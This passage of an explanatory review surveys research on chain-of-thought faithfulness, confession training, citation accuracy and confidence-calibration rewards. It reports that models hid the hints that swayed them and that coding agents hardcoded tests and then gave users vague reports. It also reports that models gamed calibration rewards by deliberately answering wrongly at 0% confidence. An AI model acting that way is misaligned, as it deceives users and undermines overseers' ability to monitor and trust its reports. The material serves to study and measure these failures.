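|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
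| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Writing out its reasoning changed the model's answer on more than 60% of the algebra questions and fewer than 10% of the school science questions. On logic questions, the model's answers depended heavily on the written reasoning but were hardly more accurate with it. Putting dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, and rewording the reasoning made little difference. On most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on their written reasoning. These results describe a model from 2023, but researchers still use the tests.

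If a model's answer stays the same when its chain of thought is removed, the chain may still have been faithful. A model that can answer an easy science question at once will keep its answer without the written steps, even if they described its reasoning correctly. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the fact can still be faithful. The same problem applies to *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026). Its genuine chains came from problems that the models could solve without help, so deleting steps should have had little effect anyway.

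These tests can reveal whether a model uses its written steps. They are much worse at revealing what the steps leave out.

### Planting a hint

To look for omissions, researchers add an influence of their own and see whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the usual procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
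3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate is the number of switches with an acknowledged hint divided by the number of all switches.

This kind of test goes back to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert swayed models without appearing in their chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hints. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a chain is complete. Rewarding correct answers in training modestly increased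 disclosure before the gains stopped. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. The five categories written in words produced 10,276 switches, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them.

| What the hint claimed about the wrong option | Disclosure rate |
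|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| It came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The models disclosed rule-breaking hints far more often than they disclosed social pressure. This pattern is unhelpful for ordinary users, who rarely give a model a stolen answer key but often mention their own opinion or refer to the model's previous answer.

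Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model. Young gives three likely reasons for the gap: blunter hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

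The definition of faithfulness alone can change the measured rate substantially. Young's companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for telltale phrases gave a rate of 74.4%. Passing the cases without such a phrase to a panel of three judge models raised the rate to 82.6%. The third method, which asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint rather than merely mentioning it, gave 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the second method and seventh by the third.

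The procedure also assumes that the hint caused every switch. A model nearly evenly split between two answers might have switched anyway, and the test would then unfairly penalize it for not mentioning a hint that didn't cause the switch.

Young then compared the chain of thought with the answer that follows it. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. But the answers may omit it because the prompt required exactly one option, and a short reply leaves little room for anything else. Either way, users who see only the answer will usually not see the acknowledgement.

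### Does a missing hint make the chain unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that an account can fail a hint test because it is incomplete, without being unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over a huge number of components, so any readable account must leave most of them out. A chain of thought could omit the professor's opinion and still describe other steps that mattered.

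They tested three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At least 80% of the chains failed the hint test for every model, dataset and type of hint. They then ran other tests on the failed chains. Replacing the chain with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. In another test, they trained the model to forget a single reasoning step. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. Many chains that left out the hint were therefore still connected to the answer.

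Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 chains and the professor hint, it reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. For hints hidden in data tags or formatting, extra samples barely raised the chance. The researchers interpret the increase with more samples as evidence that single chains are merely incomplete.

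That reading is generous. If a model mentions the hint in only 13% of its chains, at least one of 16 independent chains will mention it 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). But the user reads only one chain, which would omit the hint 87% of the time.

Their last finding is that even when a chain never mentions the hint, part of the hint's effect on the answer can pass through the chain, because the hint changes the reasoning and the reasoning changes the answer. The text is then a real part of the process, as Zaman and Srivastava want to show, but it also presents a conclusion that came from the professor's opinion as if it came from the argument. Learning that the written reasons also played a part would be little help to an auditor checking whether postcode influenced the bank's decisions.

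Whether a chain of thought reveals an influence on the answer may depend on how much computation the model needs to use it. A model can copy a planted letter without mentioning it, but if the hint requires a calculation, the model may have to write the calculation out. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) replicates earlier work by Emmons and colleagues on eleven models and supports this more hopeful view. Simple hint tests may therefore exaggerate how much a model can leave out when a task is hard.

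Developers also track how easily people and monitoring programs can read their models' chains of thought. OpenAI stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The length of a chain of thought is a poor guide to how careful the reasoning was, though users often treat it as one. Gani and colleagues found that hedging within the chain is also a poor guide to a reasoning model's confidence.

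### Training models to report their own shortcuts

A model's report can also differ from its reasoning in practical work. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) studied coding agents, models that write and run programs by themselves. Some of them cheated by making their code pass a test that contradicted the user's specification. In 454 of 467 such episodes, the agent's reasoning noted the conflict, and in 161 it described the approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating. Many of the reports to the user were vaguer, mentioning something like a "compatibility value" without saying that it broke the specification.

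Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models to describe such behaviour in a separate statement, which they call a confession. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. After answering, the model is asked for a report in which it lists what a good answer should have done, judges whether its own answer did each of these things, and adds any uncertainties or conflicts. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a shortcut does not reduce the reward the original answer earned.

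They argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn this reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the program that grades it. Cheating then earns more reward for the answer on average. A dishonest confession might also fool its judge half the time, but the model can support an honest one by pointing to the cheat. If the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time, honesty earns more reward for the confession on average.

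In one experiment, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It added "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, which helped it fool a judge that counted badly, but the first sentence labelled 12 has only 11 words. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not met the word counts. During training, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers, while the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%, even though the same weak judge scored both.

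A follow-up compared confessions before and after training. Training made the model considerably more likely to name the requirement it had broken when it had misbehaved, but changed little when it had behaved well. On one test of deliberate underperformance, confessions seemed to get worse after training. In most of these apparent failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but left out that it had done so to avoid a consequence.

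Barak and colleagues see confessions and chains of thought as complementary. Confessions can work even when a model writes no chain of thought, but because their structure is fixed, they may miss problems nobody thought to ask about. In many tests with planted hints and biases, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. This evidence comes from the method's developer, in a post presented as informal and speculative.

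#### Factual errors

Confessions depend on the model having detected the problem. A model that gives the wrong birthday with full internal confidence, for example, has detected no error to report. According to Barak and colleagues, confessions fail more often when the model was confused than when it misbehaved on purpose. That would explain why, as Yona and colleagues noted, the training did not carry over to hallucinations.

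Transfer in the other direction looks more promising. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked, then gave the models hidden objectives. Questioning them revealed the objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Without the training, the models lied and the score was 0.

The two results are consistent if the outcome depends on whether the model has the relevant information. A model that has learned to make a mistake on purpose can have information that it was a mistake, just as it can have information about its hidden objective. It may have no such information about an ordinary hallucination.

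This training could make the model worse at its main task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids that by putting the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights, which stay switched off while the model writes its answer.

### Do the cited sources support the answer?

A citation is easier to check than a model's account of its reasoning, because the reader can open the source. Measuring citation accuracy involves three separate questions. Suppose a research assistant answers a question about insomnia with ten factual claims. Seven have one link each and three have none. One link is dead, one leads to a real paper that doesn't support the claim, and the other five support their claims.

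| Question | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | 6 of 7 links | 86% |
| Does it support the sentence? | 5 of 7 links | 71% |
| Does a source support every claim? | 5 of 10 claims | 50% |

All three figures describe the same answer, so "86% of citations were accurate" and "half the claims had no support" could both be true. Researchers often call the second measure citation precision and the third citation recall. The assistant could raise its precision to 100% without supporting any more claims by deleting its two bad links, but its recall would stay at 50%.

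Checking a citation requires confirming the author as well as opening the page, because a model can attribute a real paper to the wrong person. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he had not written. Anthropic traced such errors to a signal for familiar names, which can switch off the model's default of declining to answer even when it has little other information about the person.

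It is harder to judge whether a source supports a claim. A source may support only half of a sentence, or support it for only one group of patients. Someone has to decide whether partial support counts, and that decision can change the score, just as the choice of judge changed Young's disclosure rates. An audit that uses a language model as the judge should report how often people agree with the model's judgments.

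None of the three scores measures whether a claim is true, because the source behind a perfect citation can be wrong and a claim without a perfect citation may be true.

A citation can also support a claim without showing how the model arrived at it. An assistant might read a paper and report its finding, or it might write a claim from memory and then find a page that agrees, and the resulting sentence and link could look identical. To tell these apart, a researcher could change a figure in the retrieved document and see whether the answer changes, much as Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into chains of thought. The order matters little to the reader for a single date or measurement, but it matters a lot for a disputed question, because someone looking for a source that agrees will usually find one.

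### How a correct link can mislead

Suppose 20 teams test a treatment that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one team gets a positive result is 64%. If an assistant cites only a positive trial, its source is real, supports its sentence and would pass all three checks, but the reader also needs the other 19 trials to judge whether the treatment works.

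Several links can also rest on a single piece of evidence. Five news articles about one trial look like five sources, and a review that repeats a claim adds no evidence if its writers never examined the original study. Readers can't tell from a link which kind of support it offers, whereas they could tell from Muehlhauser's "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" in two seconds. They also can't tell whether the assistant used the full paper or only the abstract.

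Changes in wording can also misrepresent a source. If a paper reports that a treatment "may" help some patients and the assistant writes that it helps, a lenient judge might still count the citation as supporting the sentence. The same can happen when the assistant drops a condition, as Muehlhauser did when he quoted his actigraphy sentence without the caveat about insomnia.

An assistant could correctly cite Chen and colleagues for the claim that DeepSeek-R1 discloses the hints it uses 39% of the time, or cite Young for a rate of 75%. A reader who followed only one of these links would not learn that Young found a rate nearly twice as high with blunter hints and a different judge.

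## Can models be trained to state calibrated confidence?

Rewarding a model only for right answers does not train it to state its confidence accurately. To do that, developers can train it on example answers labelled with suitable confidence percentages, as Lin, Hilton and Evans did in 2022, or score its stated confidence along with its answer during reinforcement learning.

### A reward for the answer and the percentage

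Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a reward that later papers use as a standard comparison. They call the method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and then receives:

reward = *r* − (*q* − *r*)²

Here *r* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer scores 0.99 points at 90% confidence and 0.75 at 50%. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% and 0.25 at 50%.

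Suppose the answer has probability *p* of being right. (An answer is of course either right or wrong, so *p* means how often answers that look this good to the model turn out to be right.) The expected reward is:

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²
= *p*² − (*p* − *q*)²

The subtracted term is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the model's expected score is highest when it states its true chance of being right. Its expected score is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

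For example, a model might have one candidate answer with a 60% chance of being right and another with a 30% chance. If it states its confidence honestly, it earns an average of 0.36 for the first answer and 0.09 for the second. If it gives the first answer but claims 100% confidence, it earns an average of only 0.20.

### Rewards that favour wrong answers

Rewarding calibration alone, for example with the Brier score, can give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. The Brier score rewards honest confidence in a given answer, but the model also chooses the answer. If it deliberately answers wrongly and states 0% confidence, its penalty is 0. If it makes an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success and states 60% confidence, its average penalty is 0.24.

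Adding a point for each right answer doesn't always solve this. With the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, the honest attempt has an expected score of 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or about −0.07.

| Reward | Honest attempt with a 60% chance | Deliberately wrong answer at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.36 | 0 |
| Brier score alone | −0.24 | 0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.07 | 0 |

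Damani and colleagues saw the Brier-only failure when they took a model they had already trained for accuracy and continued training it with the Brier score as its only reward. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy fell to zero, but its Brier score and ECE were perfect, so anyone who looked only at calibration would have ranked it first.

One experiment tested the logarithmic score on a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer. When trained with the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time. When trained with the RLCR reward, it made real predictions and got 34.4% of them right. On ordinary questions, training with the logarithmic score did not make the model fall back on invalid answers.

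### What RLCR did to Qwen2.5-7B

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 questions, after removing one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of them so that it would often have reason to be uncertain. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its level of confidence. They trained another copy with the usual reward, which depends only on correctness.

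Each test question came with both paragraphs needed to answer it. The researchers also tested the models on six other datasets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The confidence classifiers in the table are separate models that rate the ordinary model's answers.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE | Other AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
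| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary training plus best classifier on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR cut ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The comparison makes RLCR look somewhat better than it is, because the ordinary model gave 90–100% confidence on almost every question, so its ECE equals the share of questions it got wrong. Replacing every one of those percentages with 63%, the ordinary model's accuracy, would have brought its ECE to zero.

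AUROC is the better evidence that the model learned something, because a model that states the same percentage for every answer scores only 0.50. RLCR's AUROC is 0.69, so its confidence carries information about which answers are wrong, but that confidence would still be a poor basis for withholding them. The value is slightly below the range Yona and colleagues collected from earlier studies, where withholding wrong answers already meant losing many correct ones.

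On the other datasets, ECE fell by more than half but remained at 0.21. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are high in absolute terms and that the model could still assign high confidence to several contradictory answers. On HotpotQA, the model's confidence in different answers to the same question added up to about 100%, as it should, but on other datasets the total was often higher.

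The ordinary model's calibration on CommonsenseQA, one of the other datasets, is misleading. Every method got about 90% of the questions right there, so the ordinary model looked very well calibrated by claiming 85–100% confidence, as it did everywhere.

#### Did the reward or the extra reasoning help?

RLCR changes the reward and asks the model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a percentage. When the researchers asked the ordinary model for the same analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its answers shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and a developer could keep most of it without the longer answers.

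RLCR improved calibration less on the training task, HotpotQA, with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. ECE on HotpotQA was 0.36 after ordinary training and 0.23 after RLCR. On the other datasets, it was 0.29 and 0.17, respectively.

### A second model that judges the first

A developer can leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate one to estimate whether its answers are right. Damani and colleagues built such classifiers by training another copy of Qwen2.5-7B on the ordinary model's solutions, each labeled correct or incorrect. This approach can't reward the answering model for failing on purpose, because the classifier's score doesn't affect that model, but the developer has to train and run two large models.

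On HotpotQA, the better classifier performed almost as well as RLCR. On the other datasets, its calibration error was also close to RLCR's (ECE of 0.24 against 0.21), but its confidence scores were much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.58 against 0.68).

The researchers suggest three possible reasons: the model reasons about its uncertainty, it can reuse what it worked out while solving the problem, and its confidence has to keep adapting during training as its accuracy improves. They didn't test these explanations separately against the classifier.

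In mathematics, the classifier and plain RLCR both had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier had a higher AUROC (0.78 versus 0.67). RLCR matched the classifier only when the researchers first trained the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1.

That extra step lowered accuracy on subjects other than mathematics to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding an instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from this formatting error.

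### When does gaming the reward pay?

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out the general conditions under which a model gains nothing by failing on purpose. Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a right answer at confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. They set three requirements:

- Higher confidence earns more when the answer is right and less when it is wrong.
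- For any given answer, stating the true chance of being right gives the best expected reward.
- An honest model expects more from an answer that is more likely to be right.

The third requirement, that a better answer never earns less, follows from the second if a right answer at 0% confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one at 0%. An honest model's expected reward is *p f*(*p*) + (1 − *p*) *g*(*p*), and the second requirement makes the slope of this expression *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*). This difference is smallest at zero confidence, because *f* rises and *g* falls, so if it isn't negative there, the expected reward never falls as *p* rises.

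RLCR just passes the check, because a right answer and a wrong answer both earn 0 when stated at 0% confidence. If a developer doubles the Brier penalty, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one still earns 0, so the reward fails the check. Deliberately giving a wrong answer at 0% confidence then earns more on average than trying to answer correctly whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%. If the reward is correctness plus the logarithmic score, that threshold is about 65%.

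Tan and colleagues also connect this to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to deduct points for wrong answers. A developer can get a reward that meets the conditions by averaging those penalties over all possible confidence thresholds, and RLCR's reward is one such average.

#### Where gaming appeared

Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with several rewards on four datasets. DeepMath-103K and BigMath contain math problems. HotpotQA-Modified is HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, so some questions lack the information needed to answer them. The table shows accuracy.

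| Reward | DeepMath-103K, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | HotpotQA | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% | 32.3% |
| RLCR | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% | 31.2% |
| Correctness minus doubled Brier penalty | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% | 31.9% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% | 27.5% |

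The faulty rewards destroyed accuracy on DeepMath-103K but did more selective damage on HotpotQA-Modified. With the doubled penalty, the model lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, as one would expect if it gave up on the questions it was least likely to get right. Some of its replies were just "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A developer could easily miss this gaming, because overall accuracy falls only partway and the task's difficulty might seem to explain the drop.

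The conditions show when gaming would increase a model's reward, but they don't predict whether the model will learn to game during training. The model's accuracy on hard BigMath problems was about 32%, far below the 50% threshold, yet doubling the penalty barely changed that accuracy. Failure to learn a strategy that would increase reward may also be why Damani and colleagues saw no gaming when they used the logarithmic score on HotpotQA. Tan and colleagues leave when gaming emerges to future work.

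Even a reward that passes the check can reduce accuracy. One such reward, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath-103K problems from 53.1% to 33.1%. On the other datasets, its results were close to those of training for correctness only.

The logarithmic score can also be made nearly safe. When the researchers gave it about a fifth of its usual weight, accuracy stayed normal. At that weight, a model could gain reward by deliberately failing only when its answer had less than about a 0.5% chance of being right, and setting a minimum confidence can remove even that incentive.

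#### Leaning towards caution

Rewards that are highest on average when a model states its true confidence can still differ in how they penalize errors. RLCR penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating either 90% or 50% lowers the average reward by 0.04 points compared with stating 70%. Under the Brier–logarithmic hybrid, stating 90% lowers it by about 0.13 points and stating 50% lowers it by about 0.05.

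A model that could judge its chances perfectly would state 70% under either reward. Real models can't, so it matters whether a reward penalizes overconfidence or underconfidence more. Tan and colleagues trained three small models with eight rewards, ranging from those that tolerate overconfidence to those that tolerate underconfidence. The models' average confidence mostly shifted in the expected direction across that range. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K, where many answers were in an invalid format and so counted as wrong.

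A developer could use this to fit the reward to the application. For a model that helps with medical questions, stated confidence that is 20 percentage points too high may do more harm than confidence that is 20 points too low, but too much caution might be worse for a model that proposes ideas for a chemist to test.

### What does the model learn?

A model could get high calibration scores by learning which subjects it is good at, or by detecting how certain it is of each answer. These abilities would fail in different situations. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tried to separate them by training ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

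The models made each prediction before answering and wrote no chain of thought. The researchers defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They measured its consistency by how far it concentrated its probability on any one option:

consistency = 1 − *H* / ln *M*

*H* is the entropy of the probabilities over the *M* options. Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option gets all the probability. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if another option is right, so high consistency alone doesn't show that the model's answer is correct.

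Before training, the confidence that the models stated in words was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, confidence estimates from a probe attached to the network had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics left out of training. Because the second figure comes from the probe, the comparison doesn't measure how much the models' stated confidence improved.

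The trained estimates followed different signals in different subjects. These are the correlations for one model, Qwen3.5-9B:

| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, new topics | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, new categories | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The medical test covered topics unlike those in the training set. The new arithmetic category was similar in difficulty and form to categories in the training set. On science and medicine questions, the arithmetic-trained models' estimates switched to tracking consistency.

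Yax and colleagues then measured how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to the training questions. The less similar a question was, the more closely the estimate followed consistency rather than accuracy. During training, the models learned consistency early and accuracy later.

They conclude that a model learns how well it performs on the kinds of questions close to its training data, much as an outside observer could, and that on other questions it relies on how strongly it favors one answer. Qwen3.5-9B gave high confidence estimates for many of the medical questions it almost always got wrong. Its estimates never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was far lower.

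So on unfamiliar subjects, users can expect less from calibration training. It may not help a model flag the wrong answers it gives consistently, which Yona and colleagues call "honest mistakes."

The training can still be useful, because consistency correlated strongly with accuracy in the medical test and a trained model can estimate consistency after one attempt instead of ten. The finding also may not apply fully to RLCR. Yax and colleagues changed the networks so heavily that the networks could no longer answer questions, whereas an RLCR model answers and can reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence. RLCR's weaker calibration on new datasets is compatible with Yax and colleagues' explanation, but none of these studies measured whether RLCR's stated confidence followed consistency on those datasets.

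### When examples of doubt go out of date

Another problem with training on fixed examples is that they can go out of date as the model's knowledge changes. Suppose a developer asks a model for a painter's year of birth ten times, and it is right three times. The developer adds an example that gives the answer with 30% confidence. If later training teaches the model the year, it may be right every time, but the example would still train it to express doubt. If the model instead forgets something it was once sure of, the old example would train it to be overconfident. Examples that say "I don't know" have the same problem.

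Cacioli's experiment on Gemma 3 4B shows how training a model on confidence labels can change the ability those labels describe. He sampled ten of the model's answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and labeled each question with a percentage based on how many answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then trained the model to give those percentages as its confidence.

The version he had preregistered failed, and the model's AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. To avoid teaching wrong answers, he had kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right. Nearly all of these were labeled with 95% confidence, so the training data contained almost no examples of lower confidence.

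When Cacioli put the other questions back, AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control model trained on the same percentages in random order scored 0.501, so the gain came from matching the percentages to the questions. He stresses that this second result was exploratory and needs replication.

The training also lowered the model's accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7%. Wrong answers in the training examples can't be the main reason, because accuracy fell by about as much without them. The labels therefore described a model that was right more often than the trained one. That could help explain why the trained model was right only 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%, but not why it was right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5%. The trained model almost always stated either 5% or 95%.

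During training, RLCR avoids stale labels by scoring each percentage against an answer the current model has just given. If the model gets better at a type of question, low confidence on those questions starts to reduce its reward. This correction stops when training ends, so a developer who later adds knowledge or trains the model for another task would need to check its calibration again and retrain any separate classifier.

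### Criticisms and new methods from autumn 2026

RLCR can only reward percentages that the model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, from September 2026, argues that RLCR therefore cannot correct a model that almost always states high confidence. If a model states 95% in 99 attempts and 40% in one, training provides very little information about whether 40% would earn a higher reward.

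Before such training, three tested models stated confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers. Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The model had adjusted the confidence levels it usually stated to fit its average accuracy, without getting better at identifying its errors. From an easier mathematics test to a harder one, its accuracy fell by 39.1%, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

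This criticism fits some of the original results. Damani and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B's AUROC on HotpotQA rose only from 0.53 to 0.58 after RLCR. But on other datasets it rose from 0.59 to 0.71, and Qwen2.5-7B gave a wide range of confidence percentages after training. How well RLCR works seems to depend heavily on how the model expressed confidence before training.

The proposed remedy is a preparatory stage called CalibSFT. The developer samples 50 answers per question and gives each a confidence label halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model is right 30 times out of 50, right answers are labeled 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the average label still matches the 60% success rate. The training set contains equal numbers of answers at each confidence level. The model learns percentages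 from all the answers but learns reasoning only from the right ones, which avoids the choice that caused trouble in Cacioli's first attempt.

Reinforcement learning follows the preparatory stage. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports better calibration and discrimination with five different training methods, at similar accuracy. The preparatory labels come from the untrained model and can become outdated as the model changes, but reinforcement learning gives the model a chance to correct them.

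Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, raise a different concern, that RLCR costs more accuracy than the original experiment suggested. They repeated the mathematics experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and two other models, and compared RLCR with their own method. The table shows two of the three models:

| Model | Training | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | ECE on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 56.9% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
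| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | Ordinary | 59.5% | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 0.19 |

RLCR lowered the Llama model's accuracy in mathematics by 7.4 percentage points. The theory guarantees only that the best possible strategy under the reward includes the best answer, not that a limited training run will find that strategy.

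RL-ARC asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. A right answer loses points if the two percentages differ, and a wrong answer loses extra points if the model stated high confidence in its reasoning. Some of the improvement may come from teaching the model to state lower confidence in general. If both extra penalties have a weight of 1, the expected reward for an answer with a 60% chance of being right is highest when the model states about 48%. That bias would lower ECE for models that are overconfident on new subjects without helping them identify their errors. On those subjects, AUROC was the same for RL-ARC and RLCR in both models in the table, at 0.54 for Qwen and 0.64 for Llama, but it rose from 0.66 to 0.69 in Qwen3-8B.

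#### Beyond one answer with a known solution

All these rewards need an automatic way to mark answers. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) proposes to improve calibration while the model is in use, without an answer key. If such a method relies on the model's own answers instead, it will probably miss errors the model makes consistently, as sampling does.

Other researchers have extended the reward to more than one answer. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), Puri, Damani and colleagues trained a model to list three possible answers, each with its own confidence. In one example, a patient had a fever and was coughing up blood, and the model suggested tuberculosis at 40% and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. The list shows a doctor the alternatives that a single diagnosis at 40% would leave out. Producing it took an average of 510 tokens, compared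 with 1,378 for three separate answers from an RLCR model. However, the list's first diagnosis was right less often (43% of the time) than the RLCR model's single diagnosis (55%).

Calibration is even harder on long tasks. An agent that spends an hour changing a program may need to warn the user after ten minutes that it will probably fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that earlier calibration training scored single answers, not whether an agent would eventually succeed. The accuracy of an early estimate also depends on what the agent does next, and a developer can't score the estimate until the task ends.

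### Use in released models

These experiments used small open models, so they don't show whether any developer trains a released model this way. Companies' own documents may not show this either. The technical reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed gave no calibration results, and without such results an outsider can't easily tell whether a model's percentages come from training for calibration or from ordinary training.

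At least some leading models still struggle to state their confidence accurately. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six of them on judging the age of an answer's author. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the judgement was correct or higher when it was wrong. The models differed reliably in their average stated confidence, so a high percentage on this task mostly reflected which model gave it. This is one unusual task, and a model could do much better on subjects closer to its training.

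## How should a long answer mark its confidence so that readers use it well?

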